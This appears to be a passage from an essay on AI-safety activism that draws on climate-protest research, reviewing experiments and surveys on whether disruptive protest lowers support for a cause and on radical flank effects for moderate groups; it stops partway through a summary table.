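People who have worked in the climate movement don't all share one view. Nguyen left it for AI safety in 2021 and opposes a broad alliance. James Özden, who worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, founded Social Change Lab, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The group has published in peer-reviewed journals, but it takes money from the Climate Emergency Fund, so it has a stake in whether protest works.

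*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a veteran of emissions campaigns, argues that climate had plenty of disasters and policy ideas but for a long time lacked a movement strong enough to make governments use those ideas. AI now has policy ideas and has begun to have alarming incidents. The paper supports building a movement, but warns that when the public and experts take on governments and corporations, progress is slow at best. That slowness is harder to fix than the problem Nguyen raises, which is about who joins.

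### Where the three views disagree on the facts

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much say the public should have over a technical subject. But supporters of blockades, lawful protest and quiet work also give different answers to five questions that evidence could help settle:

- Does disruptive protest turn people against the cause, or only against the protesters? Stop AI can live with being disliked if the issue gets attention, while PauseAI fears losing the voters it needs.
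- Does a radical flank help or harm moderate groups? Leicht expects harm because outsiders won't tell the groups apart, and PauseAI sees some benefit as long as it keeps its distance.
- Does protest change what governments and companies do, and do those changes last longer than the ones insiders win?
- Does a growing movement make violence more likely, or does it give frightened people something better to do?
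- Is climate a fair comparison? AI has a handful of leading companies where climate has billions of emitters, which should make it easier to control, but AI also promises benefits that fossil fuels never did, and its experts are further from agreement.

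## Whether disruption turns the public against a cause

Barry Nash, a delivery manager caught up in Extinction Rebellion's April 2019 blockades, broadly backed the protesters' goals but not their methods. If most people react as he did, a roadblock makes the protesters less popular without harming their cause. But critics of disruption think that people who are angry with the protesters will turn against their demands or stop caring about the problem.

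Researchers use separate questions to measure opinion of the protesters and their actions, support for their demand (such as an end to new oil licences), concern about the issue, and the issue's salience. Concern differs from salience because someone can be very worried about climate change and still name hospitals and rents when a pollster asks about the country's biggest problems. People arguing about protest often confuse these outcomes, usually by citing a poll in which the public hates a roadblock as proof that the roadblock hurt the climate cause.

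### What people say a protest did to them

About a week after two Just Stop Oil supporters threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in October 2022, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,031 American adults how activists shutting down commuter traffic and damaging pieces of art affected their support for efforts to address climate change. Patterson and Mann report in *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* that 46 percent said such actions lowered their support, 13 percent said they raised it, and 40 percent said they made no difference. Among Republicans, 69 percent reported a fall. Even Democrats were more likely to report a fall (27 percent) than a rise (21 percent).

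The 46 percent is probably best read as a measure of how many people disliked the tactics, because it is hard to believe that a handful of activists reduced support for climate policy among nearly half the country. To answer accurately, people would have to know what they would think if they had never heard of the protests, and nobody knows that. The question also gave annoyed people no way to show it except to say that they now cared less about climate policy. Many of the Republicans who reported a fall presumably had little support to lose.

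Polls that ask how other people will react have a similar weakness, because respondents are guessing. After Insulate Britain blocked the M25, for example, many respondents told pollsters that the blockades would turn more people against the group's aims.

Random assignment avoids the problem because nobody has to report a change in their own mind. Researchers choose at random who reads about a protest, then ask everyone the same questions about climate. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between their answers must come from reading about the protest.

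Patterson and Mann built a small experiment of this kind into the same survey. Half the respondents answered the question about disruptive protests before saying whether they believed that human use of fossil fuels endangers public health, and the other half answered in the opposite order. Those who answered the protest question first were very slightly less likely to agree about fossil fuels, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. This doesn't refute the 46 percent figure, because someone can still believe that fossil fuels are harmful while becoming less supportive of the policies meant to replace them. Studies that ask about the policies themselves are a better test.

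### The protesters become less popular

The activist's dilemma is that tactics which win attention can also lower support for those who use them. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) tested the loss of support, but not the gain in attention, in six experiments, three of them preregistered. Participants judged movements that used milder or more extreme tactics, for causes that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. The researchers defined extreme protests as those people saw as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, so the category ranged from blocking highways to vandalising property.

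In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its tactics were more extreme. In the later experiments, support fell because observers thought the extreme protests were immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the movement, and they then identified with it less. This happened largely regardless of their politics or earlier views on the issue.

Jarren Nylund, a graduate student at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues found much the same reaction to climate protests. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes their two experiments, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 British adults. Some participants read about a peaceful rally with placards, and others about activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. In both experiments, participants who read about the blockade thought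 the activists less moral, identified with them less and supported their group less than those who read about the rally.

Marches and blockades can differ in size and legality as well as in obstruction, so Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) tried to isolate the effect of obstruction in *Worth the Risk?*. In June 2023 they gave 1,698 people in Germany one of three versions of an invented news report about climate activists at the transport ministry in Berlin. The activists demonstrated in a park beside the ministry in the first version and blocked the street next to it in the second. In the third, they blocked the street and drivers used force against them. On a scale from 1 to 11, readers' average support for the action was 8.0 for the park demonstration, 5.9 for the blockade, and 5.6 for the blockade where drivers used force.

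The drop was large, given that the protest moved only a few metres. The researchers recruited through social media and their own mailing list, so the sample was two-thirds male and leaned left, which may be why the park demonstration scored so well. But the drop was about the same among older people, regular drivers and voters on the right. The attacks by drivers won the activists no sympathy, which is some evidence against Hallam's belief that the public warms to people who suffer peacefully for a cause. For ethical reasons the researchers kept the violence mild, so a worse attack might have had more effect. Green voters, the activists' natural allies, rated the action lower when drivers attacked it than when the blockade stayed peaceful.

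Public opinion of real groups looks similar. Social Change Lab commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey about 2,000 British adults three times around Just Stop Oil's first big campaign in April 2022. By the end, 18 percent supported the protests and 56 percent opposed them, according to the lab's report, *Disruptive climate protests in the UK*. Only a third of Labour voters and fewer than one in 20 Conservatives were in favour.

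Extinction Rebellion (XR) did better in April 2019. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,441 people in the first 31 hours of the London occupations, before most participants had heard much about the protest. Some watched a three-minute BBC report on the blocking of Waterloo Bridge, some read a Daily Mail article, some watched XR's social media video, and the rest saw a BBC item about where Shakespeare lived. The BBC report slightly raised support for XR's disruption, XR's video raised it a good deal, and the Daily Mail article left it unchanged.

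Kenward and Brick also followed a national sample of 832 people before, during and after the occupations. Average support for the disruption did not clearly change, but opinions spread further apart, probably in part because people got their news from different places. XR collected the data and Kenward was a member, which is some reason for caution, although the data are public and the researchers registered their main analyses in advance.

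The results differ from those of the later studies partly because the studies made different comparisons. Joly and Nylund asked whether people prefer a blockade to a peaceful protest, which hardly anyone does, while Kenward and Brick asked whether people who hear about a blockade like it more than people who have heard nothing. XR was also new, had tens of thousands of people on the streets, and received fairly neutral coverage. By the time Just Stop Oil appeared, the British public had seen three years of roadblocks.

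### Support for the demands

Colin Davis, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested whether disliking protesters makes people less likely to support their demands. Newspapers can describe the same protest sympathetically or critically, and critical descriptions reliably make readers dislike the protesters. Davis (2022), in *Just Stop Oil: do radical protests turn the public away from a cause?*, reports that these descriptions did not reduce support for the protesters' demands. He reports the same result for nonviolent protests about racial justice, abortion rights and the climate, with British, American and Polish participants. He concludes that we should believe people who say they agree with a cause but not its methods.

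Davis was summarising work he had not yet published, and he gave no sample sizes. He varied how journalists described a protest and kept the protest itself the same. His method can therefore show whether irritation with protesters lowers support for their demand, but not whether a blockade lowers it more than a march.

Readers in Joly's experiment supported the activists' demands about equally in all three versions, even though approval of the action fell by two points. Social Change Lab's surveys had a similar result. Without naming Just Stop Oil, the lab asked people whether the government should stop new oil and gas exploration, refuse new licences, and make fossil fuel companies spend their profits on the transition to clean energy. Average support was 4.61 out of 7 before the protests and 4.67 after most of them. The effect size, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the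 typical spread of answers, was 0.04. Researchers usually call 0.2 small. The margin of error ran from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.10, so any drop in support for the demands that month was very small.

The widest sample of real coverage suggests a small gain in support for environmental policies. Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, and her collaborators collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over the two years to October 2025. They picked 100 at random, weighted towards those with more readers, and showed each one to about 26 people. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compares these 2,573 readers with 649 people who read nothing. Support for three environmental policies, including phasing out new petrol and diesel cars, was 3 percent higher among readers,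 from a baseline of 47 percent. But agreement with the statement "I see myself as an environmentalist" was 5 percent lower, from a baseline of 54 percent.

Those two results have opposite implications for the cause, because people who think of themselves as environmentalists are more likely to do something for the environment. The researchers tentatively think the policy gain matters more, and they suspect that some readers only meant that they were not like *these* environmentalists. Of the twelve colleagues they asked, six agreed that the policy gain matters more, one thought the loss of identity did, and five said it was too uncertain to call.

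In five of Feinberg's six experiments, however, extreme tactics reduced support for the movement's central aim as well as for the movement itself. Davis suggests that this may happen only when a protest carries a threat of violence. In one of the articles that Feinberg's participants read, animal rights activists drugged a security guard to break into a laboratory, which is more extreme than sitting in a road.

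A French experiment makes that explanation harder to accept. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested reactions to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure, in a preregistered study with a representative sample of 8,001 people. Compared with a control group, people who read about the extreme tactics were less supportive of the group, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The drop was bigger for more extreme protests. This is the best evidence the critics have, because occupying an office threatens nobody with violence and the sample was nearly five times the size of Joly's.

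Vandeweerdt found a backlash in an earlier study, which the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) summarises. She tested how people responded to news reports of two real protests, a blockade of a Danish motorway and an interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. The Danish activists opposed new motorways, and people who read about their protest became slightly more likely to support them.

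Her two studies could be reconciled if disruption makes readers less supportive of the specific demand activists make, while their support for other climate policies stays the same or even rises. Activists would then be making a mistake by blocking a road over a demand they badly wanted met. But Joly found no drop in support for the protesters' own demands, and the French experiment found a drop in support for climate policy more broadly.

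Sample size probably explains some of the conflict between the two results. Fewer than 600 people read each version of Joly's news report, so his team could have missed a drop in support as small as the one the French researchers found. I don't expect either result to hold everywhere, but neither suggests that a blockade reduces support for its demand nearly as much as it reduces support for the protesters.

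### Concern about the issue, and attention to it

Hallam counted on disruption to make people think about the climate, and it does so for at least a few minutes. In Vandeweerdt's British study, the share of people who named the environment among the country's top problems was 13 percent higher among readers, from a baseline of 13 percent. The increase appears to be in percentage points, which would mean that the share doubled, because a sample of this size could not reliably detect a rise from 13 percent to under 15. In the earlier study of the motorway and the snooker match, readers were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue.

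Some of this is almost automatic, because anyone who has just read about a climate protest will have climate near the top of their mind when asked to list important issues. Evidence from outside the laboratory is less tidy but more useful. Davis counted how often British newspapers used the word "insulation" and found that its use doubled in the months after Insulate Britain's blockades began. In June 2019, a few weeks after XR's London occupations, YouGov found the environment among the public's top three issues for the first time, and its pollsters partly credited XR's publicity.

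Kenward and Brick's national sample became only slightly more worried about the environment, with an effect size of 0.06 during the occupations and 0.16 a few weeks later, while the share of people who had heard of XR rose from 9 percent to about half. The researchers think XR probably caused part of the rise in concern. But none of the three media reports in their experiment made people more concerned, and in the national sample, people who had newly heard of XR did not become more worried than people who still hadn't. Other news that spring may therefore explain a fair amount of the rise.

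Social Change Lab found no change in concern about climate change in April 2022, and Vandeweerdt found none in either study. But in Nylund's British experiment, people who read about the blockade and spray paint were more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, than people who read about the rally. None of these climate studies found that disruption made people less concerned.

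Most of this research relies on what people say. *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore* (Mannoni, 2026) also tested what they did with a small amount of money. Mannoni showed half of a sample of 1,004 Italians a real news article about a climate protest against the Mona Lisa, and later let everyone choose between keeping a one-euro bonus and giving it to an environmental charity. Those who read the article disapproved of the protest, but they were no less worried about the climate, no less likely to vote for a green party and no less generous with the euro than the other half. The sample was large enough to rule out medium or large effects, but not small ones.

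In *Do Words Matter?* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026), 1,907 people in Britain earned up to £2 by counting zeros, read a report about climate activists, and decided how much to give to a climate charity. People gave a little less after a hostile report than after a neutral one, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Radical tactics were linked to smaller donations only indirectly, through readers who thought them unacceptable or ineffective.

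### What short experiments and surveys miss

Özden argues in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that the activist's dilemma experiments hold attention constant, when attention is the main purpose of disruption. Everyone in the relevant experimental group sees the protest, whereas in real life most people never hear about a peaceful march. A blockade that persuades each viewer less than a march could still persuade more people overall if many more see it. The difference in reach is real. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that small Just Stop Oil protests overshadowed even XR's huge lawful event of April 2023. But Özden's argument only works if the average viewer comes away at least slightly more favourable. If the average viewer comes away less favourable, as the French experiment suggests, a bigger audience does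 the cause more harm.

Experiments can also miss the effect of a tactic because they test people who have already formed an opinion about it. One more article may have no effect on them even if the first hundred had a large one. By 2023 most Germans already associated climate activists with gluing themselves to roads, and a few paragraphs from a researcher were unlikely to change that. In Joly's experiment, 23 percent of the people who read about the demonstration in the park said afterwards that the activists had blocked the street.

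Participants usually answer within minutes of reading, so their answers can't show whether an effect lasts. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive animal rights protests harmed attitudes at first, and cites the lab's other research suggesting that the harm did not last. A gain in attention could fade just as fast. Vandeweerdt and her collaborators say they don't know whether the small effects of single articles add up over two years of coverage or disappear before the next article appears.

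Surveys before and after a real protest deal with some of this, because they include people who saw partisan coverage, argued about it with friends or sat in the traffic. But they can't separate the protest's effect from that of other events. Social Change Lab ran its surveys on 29 March, 9 April and 19 April 2022. In between, the UN's climate science panel published a major report, the British government published an energy strategy, and the war in Ukraine filled the news and pushed up fuel prices. A rise in support from other causes could have hidden a fall caused by the protests.

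The lab's most quoted finding is that the share of people willing to take part in some kind of climate activism rose from 8.7 to 11.3 percent, which it translated into 1.7 million more people. The lab acknowledges that the increase was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes at once. The Climate Emergency Fund, which supports the lab, has also helped fund many disruptive groups. The lab's last survey took place while the protests were still going on, so it would have missed any backlash that took longer to build.

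Kenward and Brick surveyed the same people over time, which ensures that a change in opinion isn't just a change in who answered. But only 442 of their 832 participants were still answering by the end. Running an experiment alongside the survey was a better idea, because each could check the other. Without the experiment, we couldn't tell that the evidence that XR caused the 2019 rise in concern is weaker than the evidence that it caused the rise in awareness.

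### Whether the target or the harm matters

The studies agree that people like protesters who block a road less than those who stand beside it, and that reading about disruption brings the issue to mind. They disagree about whether disruption reduces support for the protesters' demand. A possible explanation would be that the public forgives activists who pick the right target. Campaigners often assume this when they argue for blockading an oil company rather than commuters.

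So far, the evidence suggests that disruption doesn't turn the public against a cause. Nylund's team varied both the tactic and the target in its fictional protests, which took place either at a fossil fuel company's headquarters or at a shopping centre or department store. The researchers expected readers to judge the protests at the fossil fuel company less harshly, but readers didn't. Nylund suggests that they may have seen the company's employees as ordinary people, much like the shoppers. Protests that target art don't seem to be an exception either. Italians in Mannoni's study disliked the Mona Lisa protest but kept their views on the climate, much as Germans in Joly's study did when activists blocked a street. Across the 100 British articles, what the activists did made few detectable differences, but with only 26 readers per article, the researchers could have detected only large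 ones.

Perceived harm better explains when disruption turns the public against a cause. In the French experiment, support fell step by step as the protests became more extreme, and in Feinberg's experiment the reaction began with a judgement that the protesters had done something immoral. But people don't judge harm very precisely. In a second survey, of 1,025 Americans, Patterson and Mann told half of them that activists were damaging art and the other half that they were only "pretending to damage" it, and both groups gave about the same answers. Harm also can't be the whole explanation, because blocking traffic in Berlin didn't reduce support for the demands, while blocking public transport in France reduced support for climate policy.

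How settled people's views are beforehand may matter more. Nylund thinks climate change has become so widely recognised that support for action survives dislike of the activists. Animal rights activists have less existing support for their cause. Rogers, Özden and colleagues at Social Change Lab studied the disruption of the Grand National, a British horse race, and found that it worsened attitudes to animals overall. The few people who already held very favourable views became more favourable, but the much larger group with unfavourable views became less favourable. The French results are a problem for this explanation too, since they also concern the climate. If the explanation is even roughly right, though, disruption is riskier for a cause most people have yet to accept than it was for Just Stop Oil.

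## Whether radical groups help or harm moderate ones

Most people in a protest movement never block a road, but the actions of those who do may affect how the public sees the rest. For example, Friends of the Earth might be lobbying ministers in the same week that activists from another group climb a motorway gantry for the same cause. People who dislike the climbers may think better of Friends of the Earth by comparison, think worse of it by association, or not connect the two. Researchers have found evidence for all three reactions.

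### Haines and the donors of the civil rights era

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s, while studying the American civil rights movement. Many people believed that black radicals had provoked a backlash among whites and so done the movement more harm than good. Haines looked for this backlash in civil rights organisations' "exogenous income", the money they received from outside sources such as churches, labour unions, foundations and corporations, as Mary Nell Morgan (1990) explains in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of his book.

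Haines found that as radical organisations became prominent, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP, which fought segregation largely through the courts. Social Change Lab, summarising his work, gives Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference as an example of the radicals. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines concluded that radicalism had on balance helped the movement win.

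Activists have cited this finding ever since. A 2022 Waging Nonviolence article about groups like Just Stop Oil cites Haines's figures for seven major organisations between 1952 and 1970 as good historical evidence for the theory. But donors had other reasons to give in those years, since the movement was constantly in the news and was winning. Foundations and unions may also respond differently from the general public.

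Cause and effect could also run the other way. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) points out that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention. A moderate group may also soften its demands to avoid being mistaken for an unpopular radical one. In both cases a historian would find radicals alongside successful moderates, and might wrongly credit the radicals for the moderates' success.

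### Contrast and contamination

The usual explanation for a positive radical flank effect, in which a radical group increases support for a moderate one, is what psychologists call a contrast effect. Someone who reads that climate activists have thrown stones at cars, and then reads about a climate group that organises petitions, may compare the two and find the second group mild and sensible. Most people think of themselves as sensible, so the reader feels some kinship with the petitioners and supports them more.

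Alternatively, the reader may think of both groups as "climate activists" and hold the stones against both. Psychologists call this assimilation, or, in plainer terms, guilt by association. Leicht fears the same will happen to AI safety groups because, he says, outsiders won't be able to tell them apart.

Timing probably affects whether radicals help or harm moderates. People who see the two groups side by side can easily notice a difference, but someone who meets the moderates a month later may remember only that climate activists throw stones. Simpson and colleagues also expect other people to influence the outcome. Moderate leaders can publicly disown the radicals, and opponents can insist that the two groups are the same. Both effects can also occur in the same person at once, and a survey then measures only the net effect.

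Some activists have deliberately tried to use the contrast between radical and moderate groups. In an online forum reply to Social Change Lab's research, an organiser of Singapore's 2019 climate rally described staging a "radical" protest after the rally that made national news. The organiser expected radical protest and moderate advocacy together to do more than moderate advocacy alone, but didn't think radical protest was the better of the two. Singapore later adopted a net zero target and a higher carbon tax, though the organiser offers no evidence that the protest was the reason.

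### Two experiments with invented groups

Simpson and colleagues avoided the problem of cause and effect by inventing the groups and choosing at random who read about which. In each of their two online experiments, participants read about two organisations in the same movement. The first could be radical in its aims, its tactics, both or neither. The second was always moderate, and everyone read the same description of it.

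The first experiment was about animal rights and had 1,116 American participants, split roughly equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. They first read about a group whose aims and tactics were moderate in some versions and radical in others. The moderate aims were better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, while the radical aim was for people to stop using animal products altogether. Moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins. Radical tactics included blocking traffic and the entrances to meat companies' offices and dousing delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and some of the activists advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read about a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations with singing and speeches.

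Participants who had read about radical tactics supported People Against Cruelty to Animals more than those who had read about peaceful ones (an average of 5.25 against 5.01 on a seven-point scale). They also identified with the group more (4.44 against 4.09) and thought its tactics slightly less radical, although its tactics were the same in both cases.

The second experiment, which the researchers preregistered, had 1,656 participants and concerned the climate. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group lobbied governments, ran petitions and demonstrated peacefully. Support for the moderate group, on a 100-point scale, was 73.2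 after radical tactics and 69.3 after peaceful ones. Participants' stated willingness to sign its petition or attend its events was 53.1 and 48.9, respectively.

Both gains in support are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly than a randomly chosen person who read about peaceful tactics about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

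The first group's aims did not reliably affect support for the moderate group in either experiment, so the researchers concluded that radical tactics drive the effect. They suspect the public trusts what activists do more than what they say they want, since a mission statement may be written for show.

The detailed results suggest that aims might still matter. When the first group had moderate aims, its radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points in the first experiment and 5.1 points in the second. When its aims were radical too, the gains were 0.05 and 2.6 points. Chance could explain both differences, and the researchers put no weight on them. But the gain was smaller with radical aims in both experiments, and many real radical groups are extreme in both their aims and their tactics.

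The tactics also reduced support for the radical group far more than they raised support for the moderate one. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group was 3.94 when it was peaceful and 2.99 when it was not, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. The tactics are worthwhile only if the moderate group is the one that matters. Reading about radical tactics did not make participants less willing to cut back on meat or support climate policies, so the tactics didn't seem to harm the causes themselves.

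The researchers asked people how radical they thought the moderate group was and how much they identified with it, and the answers fit the contrast explanation. The climate experiment also showed signs of contamination. Part of the moderates' gain came from participants who assumed other people supported the moderate group. When the researchers controlled for that assumption, the radical tactics had a negative effect on support for the moderates.

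Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours contrast, because participants read about one group straight after the other. The moderate group also said nothing about the radicals, and participants saw no hostile newspaper coverage claiming that the two worked together. The radicals in the experiments threw stones at employees' cars, which is very different from sitting in a road, so the results are weaker evidence about peaceful blockades than activists sometimes suggest.

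### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Social Change Lab looked for the effect during a real protest. It knew in advance that Just Stop Oil would block the M25 in the week of 7 November 2022, so it had YouGov survey a representative sample of 1,741 British people on 4 November. Supporters then climbed onto gantries above the motorway, often only one or two to a gantry, and stopped the traffic. Between 14 and 21 November, 1,415 of the same people answered the questions again. Markus Ostarek analysed the answers, and *Nature Sustainability* published a version of the study, with Simpson as a co-author, in 2024.

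In the best-known result, support for the goals of Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent, which the lab translated into about two million people. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this rise as evidence of the radical flank effect.

But the UN climate conference COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November and put climate change in the news independently of the M25 protests. The lab itself says that COP27 could account for the overall rise in support for Friends of the Earth.

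The lab's main argument rests on differences between individuals. People who learned more about Just Stop Oil that fortnight warmed more to Friends of the Earth, as would be expected if Just Stop Oil caused the warming. For each extra point on the lab's measure of awareness of Just Stop Oil, a person's support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.09 points on average, and identification with it rose by 0.14. Differences that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.4 percent, respectively).

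Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, from 2.71 to 2.92. Multiplying 0.21 by 0.09 gives a predicted rise of about 0.02 in support for Friends of the Earth, but the actual rise was 0.06, from 4.35 to 4.41. So even if the link is entirely causal, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil explains only about a third of the increase. A third of the fund's 3.3 percentage points would be about one percentage point.

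This calculation may slightly underestimate the effect. Before the blockade, 87 percent of people already said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and the protest could have changed how some of them saw Friends of the Earth without making them more aware of Just Stop Oil. But the calculation gives a better idea of the likely size of the effect than the figure of two million new supporters does.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody assigned awareness at random. By comparing each person's second answers with their first, the lab removed the influence of anything that stays fixed over a fortnight, such as age or a long-standing interest in politics, but not of things that changed. Someone who watched more news that week would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and COP27. If the conference made that person warmer towards Friends of the Earth, the data would show a radical flank effect that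 Just Stop Oil hadn't caused. Or a person might have become keener on environmental groups first, perhaps because a friend joined one, and started noticing Just Stop Oil as a result. The low probabilities don't rule out either explanation, because they only indicate that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The lab has a good reply to the objection that news of COP27 caused the pattern. If it had, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew should also have become more supportive of climate policies, which the conference was about. Support for the policies did rise, from 4.28 to 4.49, but no more among those people than among others. If anything, it rose slightly less among them, though the difference could be chance.

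This check makes COP27 a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The protest might have put some people off climate policies while the conference won them over, leaving no visible link between awareness and policy support. The survey shows some sign of such a backlash. Among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, those more aware of Just Stop Oil were less supportive of climate policies. Among those who felt closer to Friends of the Earth, greater awareness went with more support. The lab found this pattern clearly when it compared people's overall awareness, but only weakly when it looked at changes during the fortnight.

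The lab admits that the survey may also have created some of the contrast by asking about a radical group and a moderate one back to back. The study is best read as a correlation that fits Simpson's experiments. It makes a small positive effect in Britain that November plausible, but a firmer test would have sent news about the blockade to a random half of the sample.

### Experiments that found little or no gain

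The largest experiment, the French one, had nearly three times as many participants as Simpson's two combined. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports no evidence that reading about extreme tactics made people more supportive of a moderate climate group. People also became less willing to join the movement at all, which seems more like a sign that extreme tactics damage the whole movement's reputation than that they make moderates look better by comparison.

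Joly and colleagues found no effect in either direction in Germany. Readers of their invented news report felt much the same about Fridays for Future, the youth movement that grew out of Greta Thunberg's school strikes, whether the activists in the report had blocked a street or stood in a park. Their feelings about climate activists in general and their willingness to vote for the Greens didn't change either. But Fridays for Future was already famous, whereas Simpson's participants had no prior opinion of People Against Cruelty to Animals, which Simpson had invented. Nylund also told Anthropocene that he had found no evidence of harm to the wider climate movement.

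*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments with different results. In one, about an invented British campaign for greener food at a university, the radical students harassed people who ignored their petition, and a security guard was injured at their demonstration. Support for the peaceful student group was half a standard deviation higher than when both groups were peaceful, a large effect for this kind of research. In the other, about fracking in the United States, the moderates' gain was 0.16 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. The main result there was that people judged the radicals more harshly when there was also a peaceful group.

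The large British effect may not be reliable. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found a difference of only 0.03. The sample was far too small to detect an effect the size of Simpson's, but it had about an 80% chance of detecting one as large as the British effect. It had fewer women and conservatives than the British sample, which might explain some of the difference between the two results.

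### Left-wing and right-wing readers in Germany

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, followed the effect for much longer than these experiments could. They collected 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments about Fridays for Future and Last Generation, mostly from August 2018 to October 2023. Fridays for Future usually held authorised marches. Last Generation began blocking roads in January 2022 and also vandalised buildings and artworks. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to rate how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, and its ratings agreed well with those of human raters on a sample.

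Opinion of Fridays for Future could have changed for many reasons, so the researchers compared the influence of news about the radical group, Last Generation, with that of news about Fridays for Future. They called the radical flank effect positive if opinion of Fridays for Future changed more favorably after a month of articles about Last Generation than after a month of articles about the moderate group itself.

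In the short run, the effect of news coverage on readers depended on their politics. The comments came almost entirely from two newspapers, the left-leaning *Zeit* and the right-leaning *Welt*. For every ten extra articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7 percent at *Zeit* and fell by 5 percent at *Welt*. Ten extra articles about Fridays for Future had the opposite effects, a 10 percent fall at *Zeit* and a 4 percent rise at *Welt*.

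In both left- and right-leaning news outlets, journalists portrayed Fridays for Future less favourably after a lot of coverage of the group itself, a decline the researchers call fatigue. Their portrayals stayed about the same after a lot of coverage of Last Generation. By the researchers' definition, this is a positive effect of the radical group on the moderate one, although Fridays for Future only avoided a decline.

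These effects didn't build up over time. The trend in opinion about Fridays for Future did not reliably improve after Last Generation appeared, or as articles about Last Generation's protests accumulated. At *Zeit*, the odds of a favourable comment rose by 14 percent for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future, but by only 7 percent for every 100 about Last Generation. Readers who had briefly preferred the moderates when comparing them with the radicals may have grown tired of the whole subject.

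The study may understate the harm among right-wing readers. Comments at *Welt* became markedly less favourable to Fridays for Future after Last Generation appeared, while those at *Zeit* did not. The researchers don't count this as a flank effect because it was a one-off drop and they were looking for a change in the trend, but a moderate organisation would probably still care about it.

People who comment under news articles are unusually engaged, and different people comment each month. Road blockades may just have brought more hostile readers to the comment section at *Welt*, so the hostile comments there don't prove that anyone changed their mind. The M25 survey is better on this point because it followed the same people. Still, the German results agree with its tentative finding that disruption pushes supporters and sceptics apart. The researchers also tested whether anger at the radicals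 was responsible, and found no reliable evidence that it was.

### Whether moderates should disown the radicals

In Simpson's experiments, the moderate group never mentioned the radicals, but real moderate groups usually have to because journalists ask about them. *They're going too far* tested what moderate groups should say, in a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults who were not activists. The researchers translated and adapted Simpson's climate materials. They again varied whether the first group was peaceful or radical, and also varied whether the moderate group endorsed that group's actions or distanced itself from them.

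The presence of a radical group increased support for the moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from it. When the moderate group kept its distance, its average support was 4.60 if the other group was radical and 3.72 if the other group was peaceful, a gain of 0.48 standard deviations. When it endorsed the other group, the figures were 3.96 and 3.84 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Willingness to act on the moderate group's behalf followed the same pattern. Participants who saw the moderates criticise the radicals thought the moderates less radical and identified with them more, the same chain of reactions Simpson proposed.

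Moderates who endorsed the radicals lost their gain but were no worse off than if the other group had been peaceful. The contamination theory predicts a harsher penalty. Moderates who distanced themselves from a peaceful group were slightly less popular than those who endorsed it, so criticism alone didn't help. The public seems to reward moderates for objecting to something it also objects to.

The Austrian experiment had no version in which the moderates stayed silent, so it doesn't show whether "no comment" would have been enough. Simpson's silent moderates gained 0.14 standard deviations, between the Austrian results for endorsing and distancing, but the participants were American. The Austrian study also didn't measure the effects of public criticism within a movement. Supporters of both groups might resent it, and a radical group that loses its allies could become harder to restrain.

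### When moderates gain

The figures below, from experiments with comparable results, show how much support for the moderate group changed when the other group was radical instead of peaceful.

| Experiment | Moderates' position on the other group | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | silent | +0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | silent | +0.14 |
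| Dasch and colleagues, university food | silent | +0.50 |
| Kane, repeat of the university food experiment | silent | +0.03 (could be chance) |
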